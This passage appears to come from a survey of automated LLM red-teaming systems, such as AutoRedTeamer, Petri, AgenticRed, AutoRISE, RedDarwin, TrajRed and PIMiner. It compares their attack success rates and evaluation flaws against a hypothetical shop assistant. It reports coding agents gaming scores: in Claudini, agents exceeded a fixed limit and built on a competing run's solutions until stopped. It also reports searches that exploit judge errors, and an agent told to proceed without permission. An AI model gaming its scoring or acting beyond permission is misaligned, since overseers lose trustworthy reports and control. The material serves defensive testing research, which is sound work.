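| AutoRedTeamer | 0.82 | 14 (82) | 0.28 | 12 (82) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own strategies | 0.67 | 8 (60,000) | 0.02 | 258 (60,000) |
| TAP, a branching search | 0.60 | 762 | 0.05 | 723 |
| PAIR, a single line of rewrites | 0.60 | 26 | 0.04 | 25 |
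| One prompt written by a human expert | 0.63 | not given | 0.14 | not given |

The first query figure is the number of language-model calls used to generate and refine one test case. The query budget in the shop's scope counts only calls to the target, so the two aren't the same. The figure in brackets counts calls outside the evaluation stage. AutoRedTeamer used these calls to add methods to the library, which testers do only once. Spread over 240 requests, its 82 calls add about a third of a call to each, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo's 60,000 add 250.

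Fewer calls didn't always mean a faster test. On Llama-3.1-70B, AutoRedTeamer took 4 hours 25 minutes, TAP took 6 hours 14 minutes, and PAIR took 1 hour 36 minutes.

AutoRedTeamer's results are good, though less sweeping than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They report that it had a higher success rate with less computation on all four models they tested, but on GPT-4o it reached 0.69 while AutoDAN-Turbo reached 0.76. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest rival was the expert's fixed prompt at 0.14, while TAP reached 0.05. AutoRedTeamer's library included that same prompt, so some of its success comes from attacks that people had supplied. All of the targets date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are useful for comparing designs but not for judging current models.

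Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what the memory contributed, this time against GPT-4o:

| Version | Success | Queries per case |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.69 | 16 |
| No memory | 0.43 | 24 |
| Methods chosen at random | 0.12 | 20 |

Memory raised success by 0.26 and cut the number of calls by a third. The model's choice of method for each case seems to matter at least as much, since it beat random choice by 0.31 even without memory.

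The size of the memory effect probably depends on the benchmark. The memory starts empty and fills as the system works through the 240 requests, many of which resemble one another. The shop has a single goal, so most of its planner's initial memory would have to come from other engagements. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may overfit, finding narrow exploits that work on one model and don't generalise.

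### When the memory is out of date

A record of which methods worked elsewhere can mislead a planner. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measures this with a fixed library of 30 methods and a limit of five attempts per request. The researchers ranked the methods by their success on 50 other requests. When they tried the methods in that order, at least one of the five attempts succeeded for 77% of the requests to GPT-5.2, but for only 19% after they added a safety filter called Llama Guard. With the filter in place, the method ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the best.

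They then tried adding the results from earlier requests to the same target and a language model's opinion of which methods suited the request. The percentages are the share of requests that succeeded within five attempts.

| What determined the order | No filter | With Llama Guard | No filter and no past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past record only | 77% | 19% | 19% (random order) |
| Past record and model's opinion | 79% | 28% | 55% |
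| Past record and results on this target | 78% | 25% | 64% |
| All three | 80% | 35% | 61% |

With a reliable record, the extra information hardly mattered by the fifth attempt. It helped much more when the record was stale or missing, but all three together recovered only part of the loss under Llama Guard. Some of that loss occurs because the filter blocks more methods, whatever order the planner tries them in.

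Using a model to rank the options also costs money. On GPT-5.2 without the filter, the ranking used about 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) per request, while the attacks used 3,500 or fewer. The provider could reuse about 90% of the ranking's input from a cache, which lowers the bill. A limit on calls to the target wouldn't restrict this spending, which is one reason for the shop's scope to have a cap in dollars as well.

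The system in the experiment was simpler than a full planner. It learned only between requests and kept the order of methods fixed during each one, so it could not react to the wording of a refusal. But the lesson about stale records applies to any planner that starts from past success rates. If the shop changes its filter, the planner should treat last month's ranking as tentative.

The memory would be more useful if it recorded why a probe worked. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) criticises existing red-teaming systems for keeping their successes without spelling out the conditions behind them. A note that "the ticket route worked" is hard to reuse unless it adds that the search covered every customer's tickets at the time. With that condition recorded, the planner can check for it first, and the shop can see what to repair.

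Records of failures are also worth keeping. The red-teaming agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) retrieves common failure modes for similar goals along with past successes. However, a longer memory takes more computation to read at every step. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes PIMiner, a prompt-injection tester that divides its memory into a long-term library of strategies, a compact summary for the current set of tests and a record of the current case. A routing agent loads only the library entries that seem relevant.

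ASPIRE stores lessons about searching rather than successful messages. It looks for turning points in a run, such as a recovery after the planner changed its entry point, and saves the situation, the lesson and a recommended action. In a later run, evidence from the new target can weaken or override the recommendation. These lessons may also be easier to keep than test cases when a contract requires deletion. The shop's testers have to delete their traces after 90 days, and that rule would arguably also cover a long-term memory full of the shop's test cases.

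### Dreadnode's agent writes a script

Dreadnode's agent makes most of its choices before it sends any probes. It turns the operator's objective into a Python script that specifies the method, the target, the attacker and evaluator models, the number of rounds, any transforms and the scorers. The agent then runs the script, collects the results and files them as an assessment on the company's platform.

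Each method in the catalogue is a scripted loop that runs inside an outer loop, where the agent and the operator decide what to run next. The agent keeps a record of the methods it has used during the session, their results and what the operator wants to explore, so the operator can ask for another method without describing the target again.

If the agent writes a script, the shop's test lead can read it and compare it with the scope. After a fix, the shop can rerun the same script instead of relying on a planner to make the same choices twice. But the agent generally keeps the same method until the script finishes, so it may respond late to a clue in, say, the third reply.

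How much the agent plans depends on the operator. In Dheekonda and colleagues' sample instruction, the operator names the method, target, goal and number of rounds, so the agent only has to turn those choices into code. When the operator is unsure, the agent can recommend methods based on the kind of target and on data in the catalogue. In the company's case study, the agent itself chose three of the more than 45 available methods and reached an 85% success rate against Meta's Llama Scout.

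Nobody has shown that the planner chooses probes well. Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare its choices with those of experts, and they say this would require a controlled experiment. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform the agent on new attack surfaces with little attack history. One would expect a planner that relies on a catalogue of known methods to struggle there.

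### Petri looks for unwanted behaviour in general

All of these planners can work towards a specific attack goal. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, searches more broadly for tendencies such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current major version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

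A test starts from a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with more than 170 seeds. An auditor model acts as the planner. It invents a user, writes the target's system prompt and declares any tools the scenario needs. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, and no real code runs. The auditor reads each reply and sends the next message, for up to 30 turns by default.

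The auditor can also roll the conversation back. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the target returns to an earlier point with no record of what followed, while the auditor keeps the full history. The auditor can therefore try a blunt question and then a gentle one from the same point, without an earlier refusal affecting the second attempt. This would be harder with the shop's full system, because rewinding the chat would not remove a ticket that the planner had filed in the meantime.

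Petri's judge reads the transcript only after the conversation ends. It scores the target from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions and cites the messages that support each score. During the conversation, the auditor relies on its own reading of the replies, whereas AutoRedTeamer gets a score after each attempt.

The judge also grades the audit, flagging runs in which the auditor failed to carry out a valid scenario, runs that got stuck in loops and scenarios that look implausible. Meridian Labs advises users to check these scores before trusting the target's scores. Planners with a fixed attack goal would benefit from the same check, because a run that looped for 3,000 calls and a competent run that found nothing both end with "no failure found".

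Petri's results are harder to compare because its auditor improvises parts of each test. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that, by default, the auditor invents the data, the user's replies and even the software around the target differently each time. If two runs of the same seed give different scores, the cause may be the target or the improvised environment. Artificial details may also lead the target to conclude that it is being tested, in which case researchers no longer see how it would normally behave.

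An add-on called Dish addresses both problems for coding agents. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes running the target inside the software people actually use it with, including the system prompt and tools. To measure one behaviour repeatedly, users can use Bloom, a companion tool that Anthropic has integrated with Petri.

Standard Petri would be most useful to the shop before it chose a model. The auditor could invent a shop and test whether the model tends to give away other people's details under pressure. The auditor would not discover that the real shop's lookup tool never checks who is asking, because it would be testing the model with an invented tool.

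### Repeating what worked or covering new ground

A planner that has found a successful approach can refine and repeat it, or use its remaining calls on something untested. Computer scientists call these exploitation and exploration. Exploitation usually raises the success rate, while exploration increases coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible failures the test has reached.

ASPIRE gives the two jobs to separate agents. One explores, looking for new consequences, entry points and routes. The other exploits, confirming promising results and checking whether they hold elsewhere. Both work from a shared map that marks each route as untested, supported by evidence, blocked, dependent on conditions or exhausted. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites tests in which He and colleagues ran each alone. The exploiting version succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 unique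 vulnerabilities, while the exploring version succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

Comparing the two versions on success rate alone would favour the one that found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. But the 81 vulnerabilities are distinct combinations of consequence, method and entry point, and they may not need 81 repairs, because one missing permission check at the shop could account for a dozen of them.

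Damianakis and Psounis give a more general reason to care about coverage. A target is only as robust as its weakest point, because an attacker needs just one technique that works. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best available attack of type c. If the testers try only a subset S of all the types C, then

min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

Leaving out probe types can make the target look stronger than it is, but never weaker. Suppose the shop's assistant withstands chat probes in 95% of scenarios and ticket probes in 50%. A planner that never files a ticket would report 95%.

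A planner can make this mistake even when every type is available. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an unrestricted adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one type of technique. The unrestricted attacker had evidently underused that technique. They also note that two of PIMiner's seven strategies supply about 80% of the successful examples it learns from, which suggests how narrow a memory of successes can become.

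Success rates can mislead in the same way after a fix. Damianakis and Psounis cite ASPIRE results in which He et al. tested three defences. PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate the most but removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

Coverage is difficult to use as a measure because someone has to list what to cover, and a coarse list is easy to complete. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a run triggers, so one success in each would give full coverage. It also reports other measures, including how often a failure recurs in independent trials and how many findings experts reject as false.

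AutoPI's evaluation may also be circular, because AutoPI generates its probes from a published taxonomy of techniques and measures coverage with the same taxonomy, which could favour it over its rivals. Damianakis and Psounis try to correct for this by labelling every system's successes through one procedure, whichever technique the probe was meant to use, and by adding a measure of diversity that doesn't use the taxonomy. They still find a trade-off between refining one strong starting probe, which succeeds in fewer attempts, and working through the whole taxonomy, which succeeds with many more techniques. Refining a weak starting probe does badly on both counts.

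The right balance depends on the decision the test informs. The shop is deciding whether to open its assistant to all customers, and one reproducible leak is enough to postpone that. It therefore makes sense for the harness to stop at the first success, although the shop will then know about only one route.

Coverage matters far more if the planner finds no leak than if it finds one. Three thousand versions of one chat question would be poor evidence that tickets are safe. He et al. don't treat failed attempts as proof of security, and their map keeps untested combinations separate from those where attempts failed. The shop's planner could keep a similar map to show the head of customer service how many calls went to chat, how many went to tickets and what the planner never tried.

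## Planners that rewrite their own strategies

The planners described so far choose among testing methods by following a procedure that people wrote. AutoRedTeamer, for example, can add methods to its library, but how it picks a method and reacts to the reply stays the same. AgenticRed, AutoRISE and RedDarwin, published in January, April and October 2026, also search for better versions of that procedure. In each system, an AI agent writes or edits a testing program, runs it, studies the results and edits it again.

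At the shop, an ordinary planner decides whether to send the next probe through chat or a ticket. A planner that rewrites its own strategy would edit the program that makes this decision. It might change how long the program keeps trying chat, or add a step that nobody had written.

### What the agent can change

Scores for two versions of a program are comparable only if the measurement stays the same. The harness therefore fixes the goals, the targets and the judge, and the agent may change only the testing program. An agent that could edit the judge could raise its score by making the judge lenient.

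In *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes entire red-teaming systems, starting from an archive of two designed by people. In each of ten generations, the agent reads the archive and writes three new systems, and the harness tests each on 16 goals. The best of the three is then tested on 50 goals and added to the archive.

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, describe a Microsoft system in which a coding agent edits a single strategy file. The harness runs each version for five minutes and computes a score:

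S = 0.6r + 0.1(d + n + c + t)

Here r is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models count as successful. The other terms reward variety. The term d measures how much the prompts differ from one another, n is the share of prompts that are new compared with the last three cycles, c is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and t is the share of targets with at least one. The agent keeps the edit if S rises and undoes it otherwise. It also sees results for each technique and target, reads the judges' reasons and keeps a notebook.

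With these weights and four targets, an edit that loses every success on one target lowers the score by 0.025. A rise of just over four percentage points in the overall success rate offsets this, so the agent can raise its score by abandoning the hardest target.

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 47 published attack methods, converted into "skills", which are programs that an agent can run and edit. The agent revises one skill, combines two or writes a new one. Each resulting skill stays in the library only if it outperforms the skills it came from or resembles. The system discards the others but keeps a record of their failures for later attempts. It kept 65 of 72 candidates.

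| | AgenticRed | AutoRISE | RedDarwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets during the search | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, in separate runs | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3; in a second run, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini | Qwen3.7-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna |
| Search budget | 10 generations, $500 to $1,000 a run | 36 and 150 cycles, $116 for both runs | 72 candidates, about 7 hours each |
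| Main baselines | Earlier automated methods | Existing sets of attack prompts and harmful requests | The original 47 skills; three automated methods |
| Held-out test | New goals, a second judge, nine other models | Five other models | New goals, three other models |

All three systems did well against the models they used to refine their strategies. AgenticRed reached success rates of 96%, 98% and 100% on its three small targets, compared with 60%, 88% and 83% for the best earlier methods. RedDarwin's revisions raised the average success rate of the 47 original skills from 18.8% to 47.3%.

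AutoRISE's instructions tell its agent to carry on without asking anyone for permission, which would conflict with the approval steps in the shop's scope.

### Results on unseen models

The shop probably couldn't run such a search on its own assistant, because AgenticRed tries its candidates on 980 goals over ten generations and the shop's whole budget is 3,000 calls. Its testers would more likely use a strategy that had evolved against other models, so they need to know how well strategies transfer.

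AgenticRed's evolved systems transferred well to some newer models. The system evolved against Llama-2-7B reached 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The one evolved against Qwen3-8B reached 70%, 44% and 44%. The lead over earlier work is much smaller on these models than on the small ones. X-Teaming, the strongest earlier method overall, scored 95.5%, 75.5% and 47.5% on the same three models, and it beat AgenticRed on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Yuan and colleagues took the figures for the earlier methods from another paper instead of rerunning the methods.

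AutoRISE's best-known result is an average gain of 17.0 points on five held-out models. For this test, Gautam and colleagues selected 200 prompts that had succeeded in the first run and sent them unchanged to the new models. The result shows how well the prompts transfer, but not how well the strategy program would do if it ran afresh against a new target. The strongest baseline on average, JBDistill-Bench, was also a fixed set of prompts.

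| Held-out model | AutoRISE | JBDistill-Bench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 37.0% | +51.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.6% | +23.4 |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 10.6% | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 1.2% | +1.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 24.6% | −1.6 |
| Average | 40.0% | 23.0% | +17.0 |

Most of the gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to a model the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the average gain is 8.5 points. The paper also reports gains of up to 16 points on the frontier models o4-mini and GPT-5.4, but the agent practised on both in its second run. On GPT-5.2, which was not a practice target in that run, the run's prompts succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the best baseline.

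RedDarwin's test is more demanding, because both the goals and three of the models were new. Ma and colleagues compared the five best original skills with eleven of the best evolved ones. On the three unseen models, the average success rate rose from 37.5% to 64.6%. Working out the average for each model separately gives a less even picture:

| Unseen model | Original skills | Evolved skills |
|---|---|---|
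| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 46.0% | 45.5% |

On Gemini, the typical evolved skill was no better than the typical original. Success rates for individual skills ranged from 12% to 84%, so it is useful to have an agent that can choose among them. In a further test, a coding agent could pick and adapt skills, with ten calls to the target per goal. It succeeded 80% of the time on Gemini-3.8-Flash, 92% on Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% on GPT-5.6-Sol. Ma and colleagues accept that the Sol result may have been helped by one of the practice targets belonging to the same model family.

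The agent was also tested on 20 goals against Gemini, achieving 25% with no skills, 50% with the original skills and 75% with the full library. Half of the library's benefit therefore came from methods that people had already published, though each increase is only five goals.

These are the most recent targets in the three papers, but none of the papers tests the strongest models on sale in December 2026. All three also measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A strategy that works for this might not help extract one customer's order from a ticket store.

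### When the search learns the judge's mistakes

A search keeps whatever scores highest, including versions that the judge overrates. Suppose one version of the shop's program causes 30 real leaks in 100 attempts. Another causes 10 real leaks, plus 30 replies in which the assistant invents an order that the judge mistakes for customer B's. The second scores 40, so the search keeps it and builds on it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated solution can take over an evolving population in this way. In the paper's own system, a separate agent inspects each candidate before the search can build on it.

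Coding agents game the scores they are judged on. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that design attack algorithms for models whose weights they can see. When one agent ran out of real improvements, it exceeded a fixed limit and tried many random starting points. Its score on the practice task improved greatly, but the changes didn't help on held-out tests. Another agent noticed a competing run on the same machines and built on that run's solutions until the researchers stopped it.

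The agents in those cases exploited the scoring procedure, but judge models also have weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that optimising against a judge, or just sampling heavily, can find harmless replies that the judge marks as harmful. Judges can also miss harmful replies. When Gao (2026) wrapped harmful replies in harmless framing in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, the general-purpose judge models missed between 57% and 100% of them. A judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on the replies that a search produces.

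AgenticRed's results are the best checked. Yuan and colleagues rescored them with a second judge that the search had not used, and AgenticRed kept a large lead over earlier methods. Five people also reviewed 200 of the results and considered 52 of them failures. The judge had passed 13 of those 52 but had also missed 10 real successes, so it counted 151 successes to the reviewers' 148. Little of the search's measured success seems to come from exploiting the judge's errors.

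AutoRISE's evidence is weaker on this point. Gautam and colleagues checked their judges against 1,100 human-labelled replies and rewrote the grading instructions when the first version marked too many harmless replies as harmful. Under the new instructions, 91% of the judges' positive verdicts were correct. But those replies came from existing datasets. The same three judges guided the search, selected the 200 prompts and scored the final comparison, so if the agent had learned to exploit a judging error, the resulting prompts would count as successes at every stage. The baseline prompts had not been tuned against these judges.

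RedDarwin also used one judge throughout, an earlier release of one of its practice targets, although a small human check found close agreement.

### How much is extra computation?

A system that has made thousands of attempts before the test should beat one that hasn't. RedDarwin's agent made an average of 156 model requests for each of the 72 candidates, over 11,000 in all, before the test began. Some of the extra work happens during the test. RedDarwin allowed every method ten calls to the target, but it didn't equalise the computation behind those calls. The AgenticRed system that did better on new models needed an average of 324 queries per success, while the weaker one needed 49.

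A fair comparison would give the same budget to a simpler method, such as asking a model for many independent strategies and keeping the best. None of the three papers makes this comparison. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes it in four fields outside red teaming, and in each, at least one simple baseline matched or beat the purpose-built search.

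One of their four fields was the automated design of agent systems, and the methods tested included the one AgenticRed builds on. The searches picked designs by their scores on small sets of maths problems, and much of the apparent progress was luck. On new problems, the designs' scores fell by more than ten points, and a simple majority vote over several answers did better.

AgenticRed's first round could have the same problem. If three designs would each succeed on half of all goals, the top scorer in a 16-goal test would still average about 60%. The second test on 50 goals removes most of this inflation, and the held-out goals show that the improvement was real, though not that evolution was the most efficient way to get it.

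Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) counts every model call against one budget and found that, on a programming contest, an archive-based search did worse than simpler refinement. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs for mobile networks, gave each method 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of methods changes with the budget, so a comparison at one budget can't settle which method is better.

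AutoRISE has one matched comparison, in which three versions of the agent each had 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numbers, the second could also add techniques, and the third could edit anything in the strategy file. Their average success rates in the later cycles were 46%, 64% and 79%. Extra cycles can't explain the difference, but the rates were measured on the practice target and scored by the same judges that guided the search. The result fits with Gideoni and colleagues' finding in mathematics that what a search is allowed to change matters more than how it searches.

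The human-designed systems that AgenticRed starts with also affect how far it improves. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two from the archive, AgenticRed stopped improving after the second generation.

### Whether to publish

All the papers argue that defenders need these tools. Yuan and colleagues say that AgenticRed lets researchers find risks before a model is released and keep up with new models. They concede that it could help malicious users and "might lower the barrier" to building sophisticated attacks, but conclude that the contribution "substantially outweighs its risks". They plan to release the code and the best systems. Gautam and colleagues describe a more cautious process, with a safety-research licence for the prompts and advance notice to affected providers. Ma and colleagues say only that RedDarwin is for authorised research and that people should consider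 its risks when sharing attack material.

*Claudini* makes the broadest case for openness. It argues that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that secrecy helps only the attackers who would find them anyway. It also argues that there is little potential for serious misuse, partly because its attacks need access to a model's weights. That limit doesn't apply to the other three systems, which can attack a model through an ordinary endpoint.

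The low cost also helps both attackers and defenders, since a search that costs $116 and needs no special hardware is within reach of a small safety team and almost anyone else. Warning providers first gives them time to block particular prompts, but RedDarwin's main finding is that methods that have stopped working can still be used to build new attacks.

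## Testing live endpoints and tool-using agents

AgenticRed, AutoRISE and RedDarwin all attacked models with no application around them. The shop's customers will only use its model through an application, which can block an attack that works on the bare model or introduce a vulnerability that the bare model doesn't have.

### What the application changes

An input filter can reject a message before the model receives it, and an output filter can withhold the model's reply. The system prompt may forbid things that the model would otherwise do. The user's role affects what counts as a failure, since a support manager is allowed to read customer B's order but customer A is not. If the session has memory, earlier probes in a conversation can affect the results of later ones.

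Tools make the biggest difference because they give the model's output effects outside the chat window. An assistant that types the wrong order number in a reply confuses the customer, but if it passes that number to a cancellation tool, it cancels someone else's order.

### Building a profile of the target

Before attacking, a planner can profile the target's tools, data, user roles and limits. It starts with any documents the owner supplies, then behaves like an ordinary customer. At the shop, it might log in as customer A, ask what the assistant can help with, ask about A's own parcel and request a receipt by email. It might then open a new session to check whether the assistant remembers the old one. These messages could reveal an email tool, a memory that outlasts the session and a lookup tool that takes an order number. Each gives the planner something to test, such as whether the lookup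 tool accepts customer B's order number when A is logged in.

The planner should treat the assistant's description of itself as a lead to check. A model can describe a tool it doesn't have or leave out one it has, so a tool call in the application's log is better evidence.

Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a vendor's example of what happens without a profile. The security company built a financial assistant that could check balances, withdraw funds and query a database, then tested it with its own red-teaming product. A scan with a standard attack library gave a low risk score of 11 out of 100. The scan found some real weaknesses; for example, the agent revealed its system prompt every time. But none of the library's attacks targeted the withdrawal tool or the database.

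The product's profiling agent then used conversation to learn about the four tools, the database structure and the lack of rate limits. A second scan based on this profile scored 71. It led the target agent to expose other customers' records and make fraudulent withdrawals, and Palo Alto Networks used the logs to confirm that the target had changed wallet balances rather than just claiming to.

The example is convincing evidence that a generic library can miss a dangerous tool, but weaker evidence of how much profiling helps. The company built the target, sells the product and chose the score, and it attributes the difference to both persistent, adaptive attempts and knowledge of the system. A fairer comparison would give the library scan the same number of attempts.

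### Judging what the agent does

An attack on a chatbot usually succeeds when the reply contains something it shouldn't. An attack on an agent with tools can succeed when the agent calls a forbidden tool, changes a record or sends data to the wrong person. The reply alone is not a reliable sign of any of these, because the shop's assistant might say that it has emailed B's order to A when it sent no email, or send the email and reply only "Done, anything else?"

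Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) built *RedCodeAgent*, a planner that tests code agents, which write programs and run them. It picks from a set of existing attack tools, records what worked and tries again after a failure. The main benchmark has 810 cases across 27 kinds of risky action, such as deleting a protected file. The target runs its code in a sandbox, and a script written for each kind of risk checks the result, for example by looking for the file that was meant to be deleted.

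There are three possible outcomes: the agent rejects the request, accepts it but fails to carry it out, or succeeds. These are the results for one target, OpenCodeInterpreter, with the middle column worked out from the other two:

| Method | Rejected | Accepted but failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 14.7% | 29.8% | 55.5% |
| GCG, an existing attack method | 12.8% | 32.5% | 54.7% |
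| AutoDAN, an existing attack method | 27.7% | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| RedCodeAgent | 7.5% | 20.0% | 72.5% |

GCG reduced the number of refusals but succeeded slightly less often than the plain request. Disguising a request can make the agent stray from the task, so that it agrees but then runs harmless code. A judge that only checked for refusals would have ranked GCG above the plain request. Guo and colleagues used that kind of judge on another of their benchmarks, matching keywords and counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success.

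RedCodeAgent also found 82 successful cases that every other method missed. It could take up to 35 steps per case, while the other methods had one attempt, or up to three in a separate comparison. But 91% of its successes took four steps or fewer, so the extra steps explain only part of its lead. RedCodeAgent also raised the success rate on two commercial coding assistants, from 62.6% to 72.7% on Cursor and from 61.0% to 69.9% on Codeium. These results are all from 2025, and in each the attacker is the user who types the request.

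### Measuring partial progress

ASPIRE chooses its next probe based on the stage a failed attempt reached. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, also use partial progress to train a model that writes indirect prompt injections. They test the method, TrajRed, on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated workplaces. Each case pairs an ordinary user task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money elsewhere.

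For each goal, the researchers write down the tool calls that would achieve it. The progress score is

R = M / K

K is the number of calls on that path, and M is how many of them the agent made in order, counting from the first. Suppose the harmful path at the shop is to find B's order number, look up the order and email it to A. An agent that stops before the email scores 2/3.

TrajRed trains its attacking model on pairs of attempts, favouring the attempt that got further and giving more weight to pairs with a large difference in progress. The table compares it with AdvAgent, the best existing method in the study. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

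| Simulated workplace | Test cases | AdvAgent: success | TrajRed: success | TrajRed: average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 29 | 28.2% | 29.3% | 40.6% |
| Office work | 82 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Travel | 14 | 38.1% | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 16 | 58.3% | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| Average of the four | | 34.9% | 41.8% | 46.6% |

About two-thirds of TrajRed's lead comes from the 16 Slack cases, which count as much in the average as the 82 office cases. The progress score seems to help. A version trained only on success and failure reached 37.0%, but using progress scores without the weighting did worse than that version.

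Partial-progress scores can also be misleading. In one Slack case, the user asked the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages, while the attacker wanted it to copy messages to an outside website. The attack failed but scored 0.83 because the agent made five of the six calls on the harmful path. Those five calls listed and read the channels, which the user's own task also required, so an agent that ignored the injection could have scored the same. To avoid this, a tester could first run the user's task without the injection and subtract whatever progress the agent makes anyway.

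A low attack success rate can mean that the agent is incompetent. Only 0.1% of attacks succeeded against the smallest model Zhu and Yang tested, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but it also completed just 10.2% of ordinary tasks. Defences can also lower both rates. A filter that detects injections cut TrajRed's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 41.8% to 6.4%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 54.0% to 27.8%. Elsewhere in the paper, the unprotected model completes 30.8% of ordinary tasks, so comparisons are safer within one experiment. The shop should therefore measure how often the assistant still answers A's question about A's own parcel.

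### PIMiner and unfamiliar targets

TrajRed has to run thousands of attacks to train its model. PIMiner, the planner from *Agent Against Agent*, instead keeps a written library of attack strategies that it can reuse on new targets. Each strategy has a file that records which models and tasks it suits, some examples and the conditions under which it fails. After a round of tests, one agent reviews the results. If a success fits an existing strategy, the agent adds it as an example, and if the strategy worked on a new kind of task, the agent also broadens its description. It creates a new file for an unfamiliar kind of success. It narrows a strategy's description after repeated failures, so even a round with no successes improves the library.

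The researchers built the library with four target models, on 20 cases from AgentDojo and 20 from IPIArena, a benchmark based on a public red-teaming competition. They then gave PIMiner ten attempts at each new case. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Target | Used to build the library? | IPIArena, 21 cases | AgentDojo, 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
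| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The results for Gemini and GPT-5.1 are good evidence that the notes transfer to other models. The Opus 4.5 results show a limit, with only one success on each benchmark. IPIArena has so few cases that one success changes its figure by almost five points.

The researchers also compared PIMiner with PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model for each target. On AgentDojo, PIMiner did better on GPT-5-nano (53% to 38%), one of the models used to build its library. It did worse on GPT-4o-mini (73% to 78%) and GPT-4.1-nano (63% to 81%), which were not used to build it. PIMiner is cheaper, however. Querying the target models to build the library cost about $20, not counting the subscription that ran the attacking agents, while methods that train an attacking model can need 10,000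 queries and over $100 for a target like GPT-5.

While building the library, PIMiner had access to each step the target took. In the final tests, it received only the target's last reply and whether the attack had worked. A planner at the shop would need similar feedback, such as a check of the email outbox to show whether B's order went out.

### Prompt injection in system cards

AI developers now run adaptive attacks on their own models and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's main attacker is GPT-Red. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained it and a group of defending models against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a real failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still finishing their original task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes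 an earlier use of reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the results for GPT-6 Astra. The 3.77% for its predecessor also appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Digital Applied (2026) summarises Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5, and Vachhani's *When Guardrails Fail* (2026) covers the older card for Claude Opus 4.6.

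| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect injection | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injection | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
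| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
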